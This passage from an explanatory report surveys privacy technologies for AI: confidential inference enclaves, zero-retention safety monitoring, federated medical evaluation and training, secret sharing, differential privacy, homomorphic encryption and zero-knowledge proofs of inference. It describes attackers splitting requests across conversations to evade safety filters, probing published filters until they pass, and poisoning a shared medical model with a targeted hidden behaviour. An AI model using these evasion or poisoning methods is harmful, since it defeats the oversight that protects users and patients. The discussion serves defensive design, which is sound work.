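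Anthropic has published a design but has not released a service. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) describes a small program, called a loader, that decrypts the prompts and the model weights, passes them to the AI chips and encrypts the results. The rest of the inference server, which changes often, handles only encrypted data. A key server releases the decryption keys after checking the loader's attestation. This would protect prompts and weights from hackers and most of Anthropic's own software, but a separate server would still decrypt each prompt on arrival. Because not all AI chips supported confidential computing, Anthropic would also have to trust its cloud suppliers.

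Outsiders can't check any of this yet, although Anthropic was considering letting other parties run their own key servers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the accompanying white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, treats a customer's ability to audit the software as optional. Customers who can't audit it have to trust the company that owns the model.

### Attackers get privacy too

A service that hides everybody's prompts also hides those of people planning a cyberattack. An automatic filter can refuse an obviously dangerous request without storing anything, but a careful attacker splits the work into requests that look harmless. An OpenAI manager quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gave the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or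 what security tools can detect in a later one. A provider can connect the two conversations only if it keeps some record of the first.

Anthropic used this argument in June 2026, when it launched its Fable 5 model and required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It also wanted to catch criminals using stolen passwords, because their requests look suspicious only when compared with the real customer's usual traffic. Customers disliked the rule. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and Kerner cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton did the same.

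A provider that stores every conversation can be made to search them or hand them over. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. A government looking for dissidents would value such an archive far more than a litigant would, and it might not need a court order.

Both companies have since proposed a compromise. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which customers keep their conversations on their own systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customers hold. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations and send OpenAI only the category and severity of each alert, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. The one exception is images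 flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because the law requires it to report them.

Anthropic followed in September with a similar system, to be released in phases from the autumn. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This works well for a bank whose employee has lost a password, but much less well if the customer is the attacker.

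Either system should reduce the number of people who can read a customer's data. But software that scans conversations has to decrypt them first, and neither announcement describes a way for customers to check what else that software does. Customers therefore still have to rely on a promise, though a narrower one than before.

### Putting the filter inside the enclave

An enclave could replace that promise with something a customer can check. Gloria Z (2026) argues this in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. The post proposes controlling how software handles conversations instead of having people read them.

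1. The provider builds its service so that every prompt passes through a safety filter, and lets outsiders inspect the code.
2. The service runs in an enclave, and users check its signed report before they send anything.
3. If the filter flags a conversation, the enclave passes it to another private system, which decides what to do under its own published rules.
4. The enclave records how much computing each request used, without its contents, and regularly adds a summary to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

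An auditor checks the enclave's report and reads the code and summaries, but never sees a conversation. The provider could receive only confirmed violations, or only totals, such as the number of requests blocked in a week. The same arrangement could enforce an age limit by having users supply a zero-knowledge proof that they are old enough. Under a stricter idea in Anthropic's 2025 design, the loader would run the model only with a signature from a safety filter.

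If a service deletes each request as soon as it has answered, its safety filter can't catch an attacker who spreads questions over several conversations. To catch such an attacker, the enclave would have to store past conversations, encrypted so that only approved software could read them. Users would then lose a real protection that Apple's service provides by deleting their data, since stored conversations could leak through a later bug or a stolen key.

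Whoever chooses what the filter looks for could target political dissent rather than bomb-making, and the enclave would still run the filter and produce an equally valid proof that it had done so. Publishing the filter protects users against this, because anyone can see what it reports and notice when it changes. However, it also lets attackers download the filter and practise until they get past it. A provider could instead show the filter only to a few auditors, but then users have to trust the auditors.

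## Medical data that trains and tests AI without being handed over

Hospitals usually can't send patient records to a model the way chatbot users send their private data. But a model that reads brain scans has to work on scans from many hospitals, whose scanners, methods and patients differ. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a model in one brain-tumour project reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. A developer who had tested it only at the first would have thought it nearly ready for patients.

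Hospitals have good reasons not to share patient data. In *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) list privacy law, bad publicity and liability for stolen data. A hospital also pays to clean and label its data, while the AI developer may collect most of any profit. Agreeing a contract for the transfer often takes several months or more. Their alternative, MedPerf, sends the model to the hospital. The platform comes from MLCommons, the consortium whose safety prompts AVERI used on Gemini.

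### Testing the model where the scans are

MedPerf calls its method federated evaluation, and it works as follows.

1. A committee, which can include doctors, regulators and patients' representatives, chooses a medical task and a way of scoring it.
2. Each hospital prepares and labels its own scans, using code that the committee supplies.
3. The model's owner packs the model into a container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on anybody's computer.
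4. Each hospital downloads the container, runs the model on its scans and calculates the scores.
5. The hospital's staff look at the scores and decide whether to upload them.

The central server stores the scores and a record of who ran what. It never holds a scan or a model.

The main trial was the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on scans. Such competitions usually rely on small, carefully chosen datasets from a few hospitals, according to Vanderbilt University's *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025). In this one, MedPerf ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Karargyris and colleagues report that the system worked at this scale and that users mostly liked it, though they complained about thin documentation and poor error messages. Their paper also covers smaller pilots, but two of those used public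 datasets and so had no private data to protect.

Scores reveal far less about patients than a copy of their data would. A hospital can also disconnect from the internet while the model runs, which makes it easier to see what comes out. But this version of MedPerf does little to protect the model's owner, who has to give every hospital a copy. That is acceptable in an academic competition, but a company with a valuable model might refuse. Sharing the model can also put the patients whose data trained it at risk, because somebody with a copy can sometimes reconstruct parts of the training data.

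In August 2026 Google and MLCommons announced a version that protects both the developer's model and the hospitals' scans. It uses Confidential Space, the enclave product from the Gemini test, on the same kind of machine. Once the enclave has passed an attestation check, the model and scans are loaded into it, where the hospitals, the developer and Google can't read them.

Researchers in the tumour project are already using it to test models on private MRI scans from institutions in several countries. Mitchell names Spyridon Bakas of Indiana University, Yury Velichko of Northwestern University and Amber Simpson of the University of Alberta. The 95% and 63% scores come from this validation work, but Mitchell does not say whether the enclave produced them, or how many scans and hospitals were involved. The scores are good evidence that models need testing at more than one hospital, but they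 don't show much about how well the enclave works.

In 2023 the scans stayed in the hospital, but the new version sends them, encrypted, to a machine in Google's cloud. The hospital therefore has to trust the chip makers and Google, including to guard against the physical attacks that worry Schneier. But Google has less reason to cheat here than in the Gemini test, because its own model isn't being tested.

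### Training a model on scans that stay put

Federated learning applies the same idea to training. A server sends every hospital a copy of the current model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' scans, then sends back an update, which is the change in the model's weights. If hospital k has n_k of the n scans and its update is Δ_k, the server usually adds the weighted average, Σ (n_k/n)Δ_k, to the shared model. It then sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats.

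An early brain-tumour study trained a model on scans from 71 institutions on six continents without the institutions handing them over, according to Intel, which ran the study with the University of Pennsylvania. Pati and colleagues reported that the model outlined the part of a tumour that surgeons can target 33% better than a model trained on public data, and the whole tumour 23% better. Intel's announcement described the first result as a 33% improvement in "detection", which is a different task. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, repeats the 33% figure and credits it to confidential computing, though most of the improvement surely came from the extra scans.

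MLCommons reports that a successor study trained a model on 10,208 scans at 53 sites and then used MedPerf to test it on another 1,568 scans at seven sites. Researchers in other fields are trying the method too. In March 2026, they were testing eight projects on a shared platform with de-identified records from four American cancer centres, including Fred Hutch (2026).

Federated learning does not always match the result of training on all the data in one place, although MLCommons describes the two as the same. If one hospital sees mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, their updates can change the model in conflicting ways, and averaging them may produce a model that serves neither group well. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warns of unexpected imbalances in accuracy and of risks to privacy.

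Updates pose a privacy risk because they are calculated from patients' records, and sometimes the calculation can be reversed. One very simple model multiplies each number in a patient's record x by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If a hospital trains it on one patient and the prediction is off by e, one step of the standard method changes the weights by −2ηex and the constant by −2ηe, where η is the step size. Anyone who sees the update can divide the change in the weights by the change in the constant to get x, the patient's whole record.

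Real updates combine data from many patients and come from far more complicated models, so an attacker usually recovers less exact information. It may still be enough to tell whether a particular person was in the training data, which reveals that the person has cancer if everyone in the data does.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

The server needs only the total of the updates, so hiding the individual updates from it would be safer. Secret sharing, a common basis for secure multi-party computation, makes this possible.

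Three hospitals have 12, 30 and 7 cases of a rare disease. They want to know the total without revealing their own counts. They agree to work modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each hospital splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 99, and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count, modulo 100. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

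| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (12 cases) | 45 | 83 | 84 |
| Hospital B (30 cases) | 71 | 6 | 53 |
| Hospital C (7 cases) | 20 | 94 | 93 |
| Column total, modulo 100 | 36 | 83 | 30 |

Hospital A's shares, for instance, add up to 212, or 12 modulo 100. Each hospital adds up the column of shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals, 36, 83 and 30, add up to 149, or 49 modulo 100, which matches the sum of the hospitals' original numbers, 12 + 30 + 7.

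Hospital B has received only the number 83 from Hospital A. The other two shares could be anything, so 83 is equally compatible with every count from 0 to 99. This secrecy does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so a faster computer would not help Hospital B. The hospitals must choose a modulus larger than any possible total, or they could not tell 49 cases from 149.

If the hospitals use model updates instead of case counts, the server learns only the sum of the updates. Multiplying two shared secrets takes more work than adding them, because the product includes terms that combine one hospital's share with another's. The hospitals therefore have to exchange messages at every multiplication, and training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications.

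Simpler uses are more practical. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* (Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues, 2024) describes a European pilot involving university hospitals in Munich and Rome. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues) studies a two-party version in which a company keeps its imaging model secret and a hospital keeps its scans secret. This arrangement resembles Google's version of MedPerf but doesn't rely on an enclave.

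Many of these systems assume participants may try to learn each other's data but will follow the rules, as *Accurate training of the Cox proportional hazards model on vertically-partitioned data* explains. If Hospital C enters 70 instead of 7, the total will be wrong, but the shares will look normal.

The example has another weakness, which cryptography cannot remove. Hospitals B and C can add their own counts to get 37, subtract that from the total of 49, and learn that Hospital A has 12 cases. They can do this even though the secret sharing worked properly, because they need only the total and their own counts.

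### How much a result may reveal

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to results. Suppose M is a procedure that takes a set of patient records and publishes a result. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In words, adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures how much the result may reveal about one person. At ε = 0 the result doesn't depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

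If an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain customer is among the 49 cases, seeing a result published with ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 52.5%. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is above 99.99%, which guarantees almost no privacy. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε therefore tells people very little about how well their data is protected.

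The hospitals can publish the total of 49 with a given ε by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. With ε = 1, the published figure is typically off by about one case, which hardly matters. With ε = 0.1, it is typically off by ten, which is a lot for a rare disease but would be trivial in a country with 49,000 cases. Strong privacy therefore distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones, which is a drawback for a method meant to help with rare tumours.

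The privacy losses also add up. Ten results at ε = 0.1 lose as much privacy as one at ε = 1, so somebody has to track a privacy budget and refuse further questions when it runs out. The same technique works in training, where the software caps each patient's influence on an update and adds noise before anyone sees the update.

The definition protects individual patients but not Hospital A, because noise of about one case does not hide its 12 cases. It also does not stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. If a study finds that smokers get more lung cancer, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not he took part.

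### Calculating on encrypted scans

A hospital that wants to run a company's model on one patient's scan could send the scan encrypted with homomorphic encryption, which requires neither a trusted chip nor a group of cooperating institutions. A toy version with small numbers shows the principle but is easy to break.

The hospital picks a secret key, say 1001. To encrypt a digit, it adds a random multiple of 10 as noise and a random multiple of the key. It encrypts 3 as 37 × 1001 + 20 + 3 = 37,060, and 4 as 52 × 1001 + 10 + 4 = 52,066. To decrypt, it divides by 1001 and takes the last digit of the remainder.

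The company, which doesn't know the key, can add the two encrypted numbers and get 89,126. The hospital divides this by 1001, finds a remainder of 37 and takes the last digit, 7, which is 3 + 4. Multiplication works too. The product of the encrypted numbers leaves a remainder of 322, which has the same last digit as 3 × 4 = 12.

However, the noise grows with every step. If the company multiplies by the encrypted 4 again, the remainder should be 322 × 14 = 4,508. That is larger than the key, so the hospital gets 504 and reads off 4, when the right answer is 8. Real schemes, which rest on harder mathematical problems about lattices, also accumulate noise. They handle it with bootstrapping, a slow operation that reduces the noise in an encrypted number so that the calculation can continue, and a language model needs a great many of these operations.

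The latest measurements show that this is still slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens through Meta's Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100. Eight newer graphics chips cut this to 21.6 seconds. These times cover only reading the prompt, and the team did not measure how long the model would take to write an answer.

Generating text is much harder because each new token depends on the one before. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that generates text entirely under encryption, so the user can send a prompt, disconnect and collect the answer later. It was tested on the smallest version of GPT-2, the old model from the 2024 enclave pilot. On one H100, the system took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each token after that. At that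 rate, a 100-token answer, a short paragraph, would take about 16 hours. Most of the time for each token went to 1,072 refreshes of about 0.37 seconds each.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for the larger Llama-3-8B. The system achieves this partly by not choosing the next token under encryption, so, as Kanpak and Unat point out, the user's computer has to stay online to choose it. At 100 seconds per token, the system is still roughly 20,000 times slower than a similar unencrypted model in the Cambridge audit study, which produced 202 tokens a second.

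Specialised models can run far faster. *CipherGenome (2026)* reports taking 5.03 seconds to process 1,024 tokens of genetic data with a method of this kind, against 1.33 seconds without protection. That delay is worth accepting for a hospital analysing a genome, but enclaves will remain the only practical choice for general chatbots for some time.

### Access without copies, for regulators and researchers

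MedPerf shows that an outsider can learn from private data without getting a copy of it or taking the company's word, at least when the questions can be written in advance as code. Much AI policy is based on the assumption that those are the only two options. A regulator could require a developer to show how its diagnostic model performs at 30 hospitals without any hospital having to release a scan, which would make privacy law a weaker excuse for not testing.

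Social media is an obvious place to try the same approach. Outside researchers want to know whether recommendation systems lead people towards extremist videos, but the evidence is in users' viewing histories, which platforms have both good and bad reasons to withhold. New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques. The governments and technology companies that joined promised to act against terrorist content online. OpenMined announced a partnership with Microsoft on privacy-preserving research for the Call, and another with Twitter on making Twitter's algorithms more transparent. As in the 2024 pilot, PySyft would run a researcher's code on the real data only after the platform had approved the code.

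The approval step protects users, but it also lets a platform reject embarrassing questions. Platforms can already do that by refusing access, so researchers lose nothing. A law requiring access would still have to specify which questions a company must answer and who settles disputes, because PySyft can't determine either.

On 27 March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI systems, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use PySyft and its successors to run evaluations where the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards, including for measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. Measuring this requires private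 data from employers, who, like hospitals, are reluctant to share it. The announcement doesn't name any specific tests or require developers to take part.

If such tests become routine, the main constraint will probably be people's time, as it was in the enclave pilots. In *Linking public and private neuroimaging data with decentralized analysis via NeuroFLAME Vaults* (2026), Baker, Panta and colleagues save time by having each site prepare its brain scans once and leave them continuously available for approved kinds of analysis. They reproduced known findings on schizophrenia and substance use this way, without anyone coordinating a session. In a proof of concept that MLCommons built with Intel and Notre Dame, a hospital puts its data in an enclave with a smart contract that states who may use them and how, so the hospital no longer has to run every request itself.

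### Bad data and unwilling patients

Data that nobody can see are hard to check. In the tumour study, each hospital asked its own expert to mark the tumours, and MLCommons admits that the experts' experience and the quality of their work varied. If a model scores 63% at a hospital, either the model or the hospital's labels could be poor, and somebody who could look at the scans would soon find out which. Signatures don't solve this. Allen and colleagues note, in discussing oracles, that proof of where data came from does not show that the data are correct.

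Deliberate sabotage is worse. A hacker who controls one hospital's computers could label tumours as healthy tissue and send the resulting update to the shared model. Secret sharing hides individual updates even from the project's engineers, who might otherwise notice that one looked strange. The project can cap the size of each update and test the model at every site after each round, which should catch crude attacks. An attacker who changes the model's behaviour only on one rare kind of scan would be much harder to catch.

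The law on these methods is also less settled than the mathematics behind them. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* argues that data protected by a combination of homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation can count as anonymised under European privacy law, which would spare hospitals much of the paperwork. Karargyris and colleagues are more cautious, and write that no technical safeguard should fully replace legal obligations. Their view seems safer, because encryption can keep a patient's record secret while a company uses it to build a product she objects to. MedPerf calls the hospital the "data owner", but whether a hospital may offer its patients' scans for commercial training, and who should share in the profits, depends on consent and national law.

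Easier access will also help people with bad intentions. If developers can train on records from every hospital without negotiating for copies, they will build better diagnostic models sooner, but the same tools would open up laboratory data that could make a model more useful for designing pathogens. A government could use them to search medical files as easily as the phone records in Garfinkel's example. The months of negotiation that MedPerf is meant to shorten are mostly waste, but they give a hospital's lawyers and ethics board time to ask what the data are for.

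## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model was run or trained as claimed

Most of the services described so far rely on an enclave, so their users have to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. A provider could remove the need for that trust by attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that the answer came from the model with the published hash.

Customers have a commercial reason to want proof that a model was run as claimed. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a service which routes questions to other companies' models could quietly substitute a cheaper one, and that an intruder could alter an answer on its way to the customer. The customer can't reliably detect either from the text. Anthropic also suggests proofs could help check whether developers are keeping to an agreed pace of AI development.

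Discussions of these proofs often conflate three claims that a provider may want to prove: that an output came from a particular model, that a model came from a particular training process, or that the training had a stated property, such as protecting the privacy of the people in the data. Researchers have made the most progress on proving the first.

### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

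Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each layer multiplies a grid that represents the text by grids of weights. A proof would be pointless if the customer had to redo every multiplication, so proof systems need a faster way to check them. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple one in the 1970s.

Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A provider claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random list of numbers, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies B by it to get (17, 23). Multiplying A by (17, 23) gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by r also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, multiplying C by r would give (63, 145) instead, and the claim would fail.

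This test lets the checker avoid multiplying A by B. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, it takes three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the method taught in schools.

A false product can still pass if r hides the error. The change from 50 to 51 goes undetected only if the second number in r is 0. More generally, if the checker fixes all the numbers in r except the one that multiplies a wrong entry, at most one value of that number makes the two sides agree. Proof systems draw these numbers from a large finite field, which here means the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with sums and products that wrap around like the hours on a clock. A false product then passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Many systems use a p of about 2²⁵⁶, which makes this probability negligible in practice.

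The provider must not know r before it commits to C. If it knew that r was (1, 2), it could replace the last row of C with (45, 49) and still pass the check, because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143. Most systems therefore calculate the random numbers from a hash of everything the provider has already committed to, so any later change to C would also change r.

Freivalds' test alone hides nothing, because the checker needs to see all three matrices, including B, which holds the provider's weights. Releasing only intermediate results such as (17, 23) would still leak information, because each result gives the checker equations about the weights, and with enough equations the checker could work out the weights. To make the test zero-knowledge, the provider commits to the matrices and then proves that the committed numbers pass the test, using extra random numbers to mask every value the checker sees.

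### How ZK-DeepSeek proves an answer

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes how to use zero-knowledge proofs to verify inference by ZK-DeepSeek, an adapted version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion weights.

1. The provider hashes the weights and publishes the hashes as a commitment.
2. It converts the model to whole numbers, because the proof system can't handle decimals directly. With a scale of 100, for example, 0.73 becomes 73 and 1.25 becomes 125. Their product is 9,125, which the provider has to scale back down to 91. It supplies the 91 and a remainder of 25, and the proof confirms that 91 × 100 + 25 = 9,125 and that the remainder is below 100.
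3. It runs the model and proves each operation separately. For matrix products it uses a relative of Freivalds' test. For functions such as exponentials, it takes the answers from a fixed table and proves that every pair of input and output appears there.
4. It proves that each operation started from the numbers the previous one produced, by comparing short fingerprints of the two.
5. It merges the proofs in pairs. Checking two proofs is itself a computation, so the provider can prove that it checked them and found them valid. It repeats this until one proof covers everything.
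6. The customer checks the last proof against the published hashes.

The matrix test in step 3 reduces the comparison to a single number. It builds r from the powers of one random number z, so z = 2 gives the same r as before, (1, 2). It then combines the two results, 63 and 143, into 63 + 4 × 143 = 635. The provider can also compute this number directly from A and B. Compressing the columns of A gives 13 and 18, compressing the rows of B gives 17 and 23, and 13 × 17 + 18 × 23 is also 635. For one real matrix product from DeepSeek, this cuts the number of multiplications the proof has to cover from about 88 million to about 4 million.

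A similar trick covers a step that doesn't look like arithmetic. DeepSeek sends each token to only eight of 256 groups of weights, called experts, and the provider has to prove that it chose the eight with the highest scores. It sorts the scores and proves that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the original. To compare the lists 3, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, it picks a random number, say 10, subtracts each entry from it and multiplies the results. Both lists give 504. A list with a 4 in place of the 3 would give 432.

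The merged proofs take up 32 to 36 kilobytes, and checking one takes about a third of a second, however much computation it covers. Proving eight parts of the model on a 24-token prompt took Wang a total of 80 hours on the CPU of a powerful desktop computer. A single matrix product took 57 of those hours, and each of the model's attention blocks contains eleven matrix products. Wang did not report a proof of a complete answer, so the paper's conclusion that verifiable AI is "already within reach" went well beyond its evidence.

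Proofs about the weights took about 95% of the time for that matrix product. Wang says the provider can reuse these proofs for later questions, which would cut the 57 hours to under three. But the proofs depend on the random number z, so reusing them means reusing z. A provider that already knows z could choose errors that cancel out, so a secure version would need some protection against this.

### What a proof of an answer costs

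Other systems had already done better on smaller models. zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves one pass through GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds. zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) takes about 13 minutes on one graphics chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Both figures appear in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which compares published systems and measures six of them. These two systems prove only one pass through the model, and a model makes another pass for each token it writes. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once.

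In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable announced a much faster system. It handles Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, at 53 tokens a second on one NVIDIA H100. The company wrote that people had considered practical proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the IT company noze, compares that statement with Attestable's own technical post. There, Attestable describes the results as early and reports a limit of about 16,000 tokens per conversation, compared with the model's normal 256,000. The company didn't name the proof system in the post, and as of 12 August outsiders could not repeat the tests.

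Anthropic's open-source FlashProve, released on 2 November, goes further. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), it produces proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens a second on one H100. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models. Like DeepSeek, Llama 4 Maverick uses only some of its experts for each token, so running it and producing proofs take less computation than its size suggests.

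The proofs are still expensive to produce. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, and *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself describes the system as "intermediate progress". No company will pay for that overhead on every chatbot reply, but the cost would be trivial for a few thousand answers in an audit.

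Xia and colleagues explain why these proofs take so much computation. AI chips are fast because they work with numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits, which take the chip several operations to multiply. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result, and the provider has to commit to most of them. No single part of the work takes the most time in every system, so a chip that speeds up one part may barely reduce the total time. When the researchers tried four improvements to zkLLM's software in turn, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and the time for one layer fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

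Memory is often a tighter limit than time. In tests, another system, DeepProve, needed 260 gigabytes of RAM to prove how a model with only 270 million weights processed 1,024 tokens. It failed on a model with 7 billion weights in every configuration tested.

### Proving how a model was trained

A training run consists of many steps. In each step, the software runs the model on some data, measures the error, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights. To prove that a model came from a particular run, the developer has to show that every adjustment followed from the committed data and the previous step's weights.

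The systems that work on language models mostly prove low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of training that adjusts a finished model for a new purpose and takes less computation. If a layer has a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA keeps W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. The layer then uses W + BA. B and A together contain 131,072 numbers to learn, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

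When Xia and colleagues tested a system called VeriLoRA, it took 327 seconds to prove one training step on a model with 13 billion weights. Its developers report that a proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a company that had spent $100 million on computing for a training run would need $100 billion to prove it. Proving a whole run is therefore not feasible for the largest models with these methods.

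Proving a property can take much less computation than proving every step, depending on the property. VeriDP proves that training applied the caps and noise that differential privacy requires. A hospital could ask for such a proof before its patients' scans went into a shared model. But VeriDP still has to cover each step, and the largest network reported for it has 11.2 million weights.

A system called zkLLMPoT instead proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor picks. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, so zkLLMPoT is the only one of these approaches that might suit a frontier model soon. However, two very different training runs can produce the same score, so the proof can't establish which data the developer used.

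The table lists the leading systems for each claim. The figures come from Xia and colleagues, except FlashProve's, which Razzaq reports, and Attestable's checking time, which noze reports. A dash means Xia and colleagues give no figure.

| Claim | System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output came from this model | FlashProve | 400 billion | 110 tokens a second | – | – |
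| | Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MB | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| | zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB | – |
| The model came from this training | VeriLoRA | 13 billion, LoRA only | 327 seconds a step | – | 47 seconds a step |
| The training protected privacy | VeriDP | 102,000 | 10.6 seconds a step | 0.004 MB | Under 0.001 seconds |
| The trained model reaches this score | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | – | Under 0.5 seconds |

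The systems ran on different machines and at different security levels, so the times are only a rough guide to which is faster. zkLLMPoT's figure also covers only some of the model's operations.

### A credit-scoring audit for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires evidence that high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, meet standards for transparency, robustness and human oversight. Companies would rather not reveal their models to provide it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework that is meant to make zero-knowledge proofs a routine part of compliance audits.

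The framework's example is a bank that has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. The bank's technical staff choose a proof system and record what the audit is for and why the system suits it. The bank commits to the model and to a set of inputs that the regulator has approved. It produces a proof that the committed model gave a certain score for one of those inputs, and the auditor checks the proof. The software keeps a record of each stage so that another auditor can repeat the check years later. Many of the most compact proofs rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, so the framework also records whether a proof has this weakness.

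The tests used models far smaller than a chatbot. The smallest was a formula with 110 weights that predicts income, and the largest was an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, over 100,000 times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. Proofs for the two smallest models took between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds to make and under 0.4 seconds to check. Proofs for the image classifiers took about 7.8 seconds regardless of the model's size, because the proof system pads every model to a fixed number of rows, which was the same for all five versions. The framework's own administration added about half a second to each audit.

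These tests show that the software works and wastes little time. They covered only the first of the three claims, although the framework also allows for audits of training and data. The example was invented, and trials with real companies are still to come. A proof about arithmetic can't show that a person oversees the system or that refusing a certain applicant was fair, so human auditors would still have to check most of what the Act requires. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this and present the proof as one piece of evidence.

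### Rounding

Because of step 2 of ZK-DeepSeek, the proof covers a whole-number version of the model, not the original. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that current tools can introduce an error of up to 0.1%. On a credit score of 600, that is up to 0.6 points, which matters to an applicant right at the cutoff.

The effect can be larger. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The whole-number versions agreed with the originals about which of two answers was better in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons. In the worst case, about one comparison in fifteen would therefore get a valid proof of a verdict that the original model would have reversed. A company can avoid this mismatch by also giving customers the whole-number version, but then it has to test that version and accept any loss of quality.

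Rounding can also make a proof certify something false. A robustness certificate states that no small change to an input, such as a few altered pixels, can change a model's decision. The software calculates the lowest margin by which the decision could win and issues the certificate if that margin is above zero. If the true figure is −0.0004 but accumulated rounding turns it into 0.0001, the certificate is wrong even though the proof of the calculation is valid. Baluta (2026) found in *Azkaban* that earlier zero-knowledge systems had overlooked this problem. Her system calculates ranges that are guaranteed to contain the true value despite rounding. It is also up to a hundred times faster than the previous best system for proving that a model treats similar people alike, though it works on simpler networks than those behind chatbots.

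### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Better engineering will reduce both the rounding errors and the computing resources that proofs require. A more serious limit is that a proof covers only the computation someone specified, which may not be the one the customer cares about.

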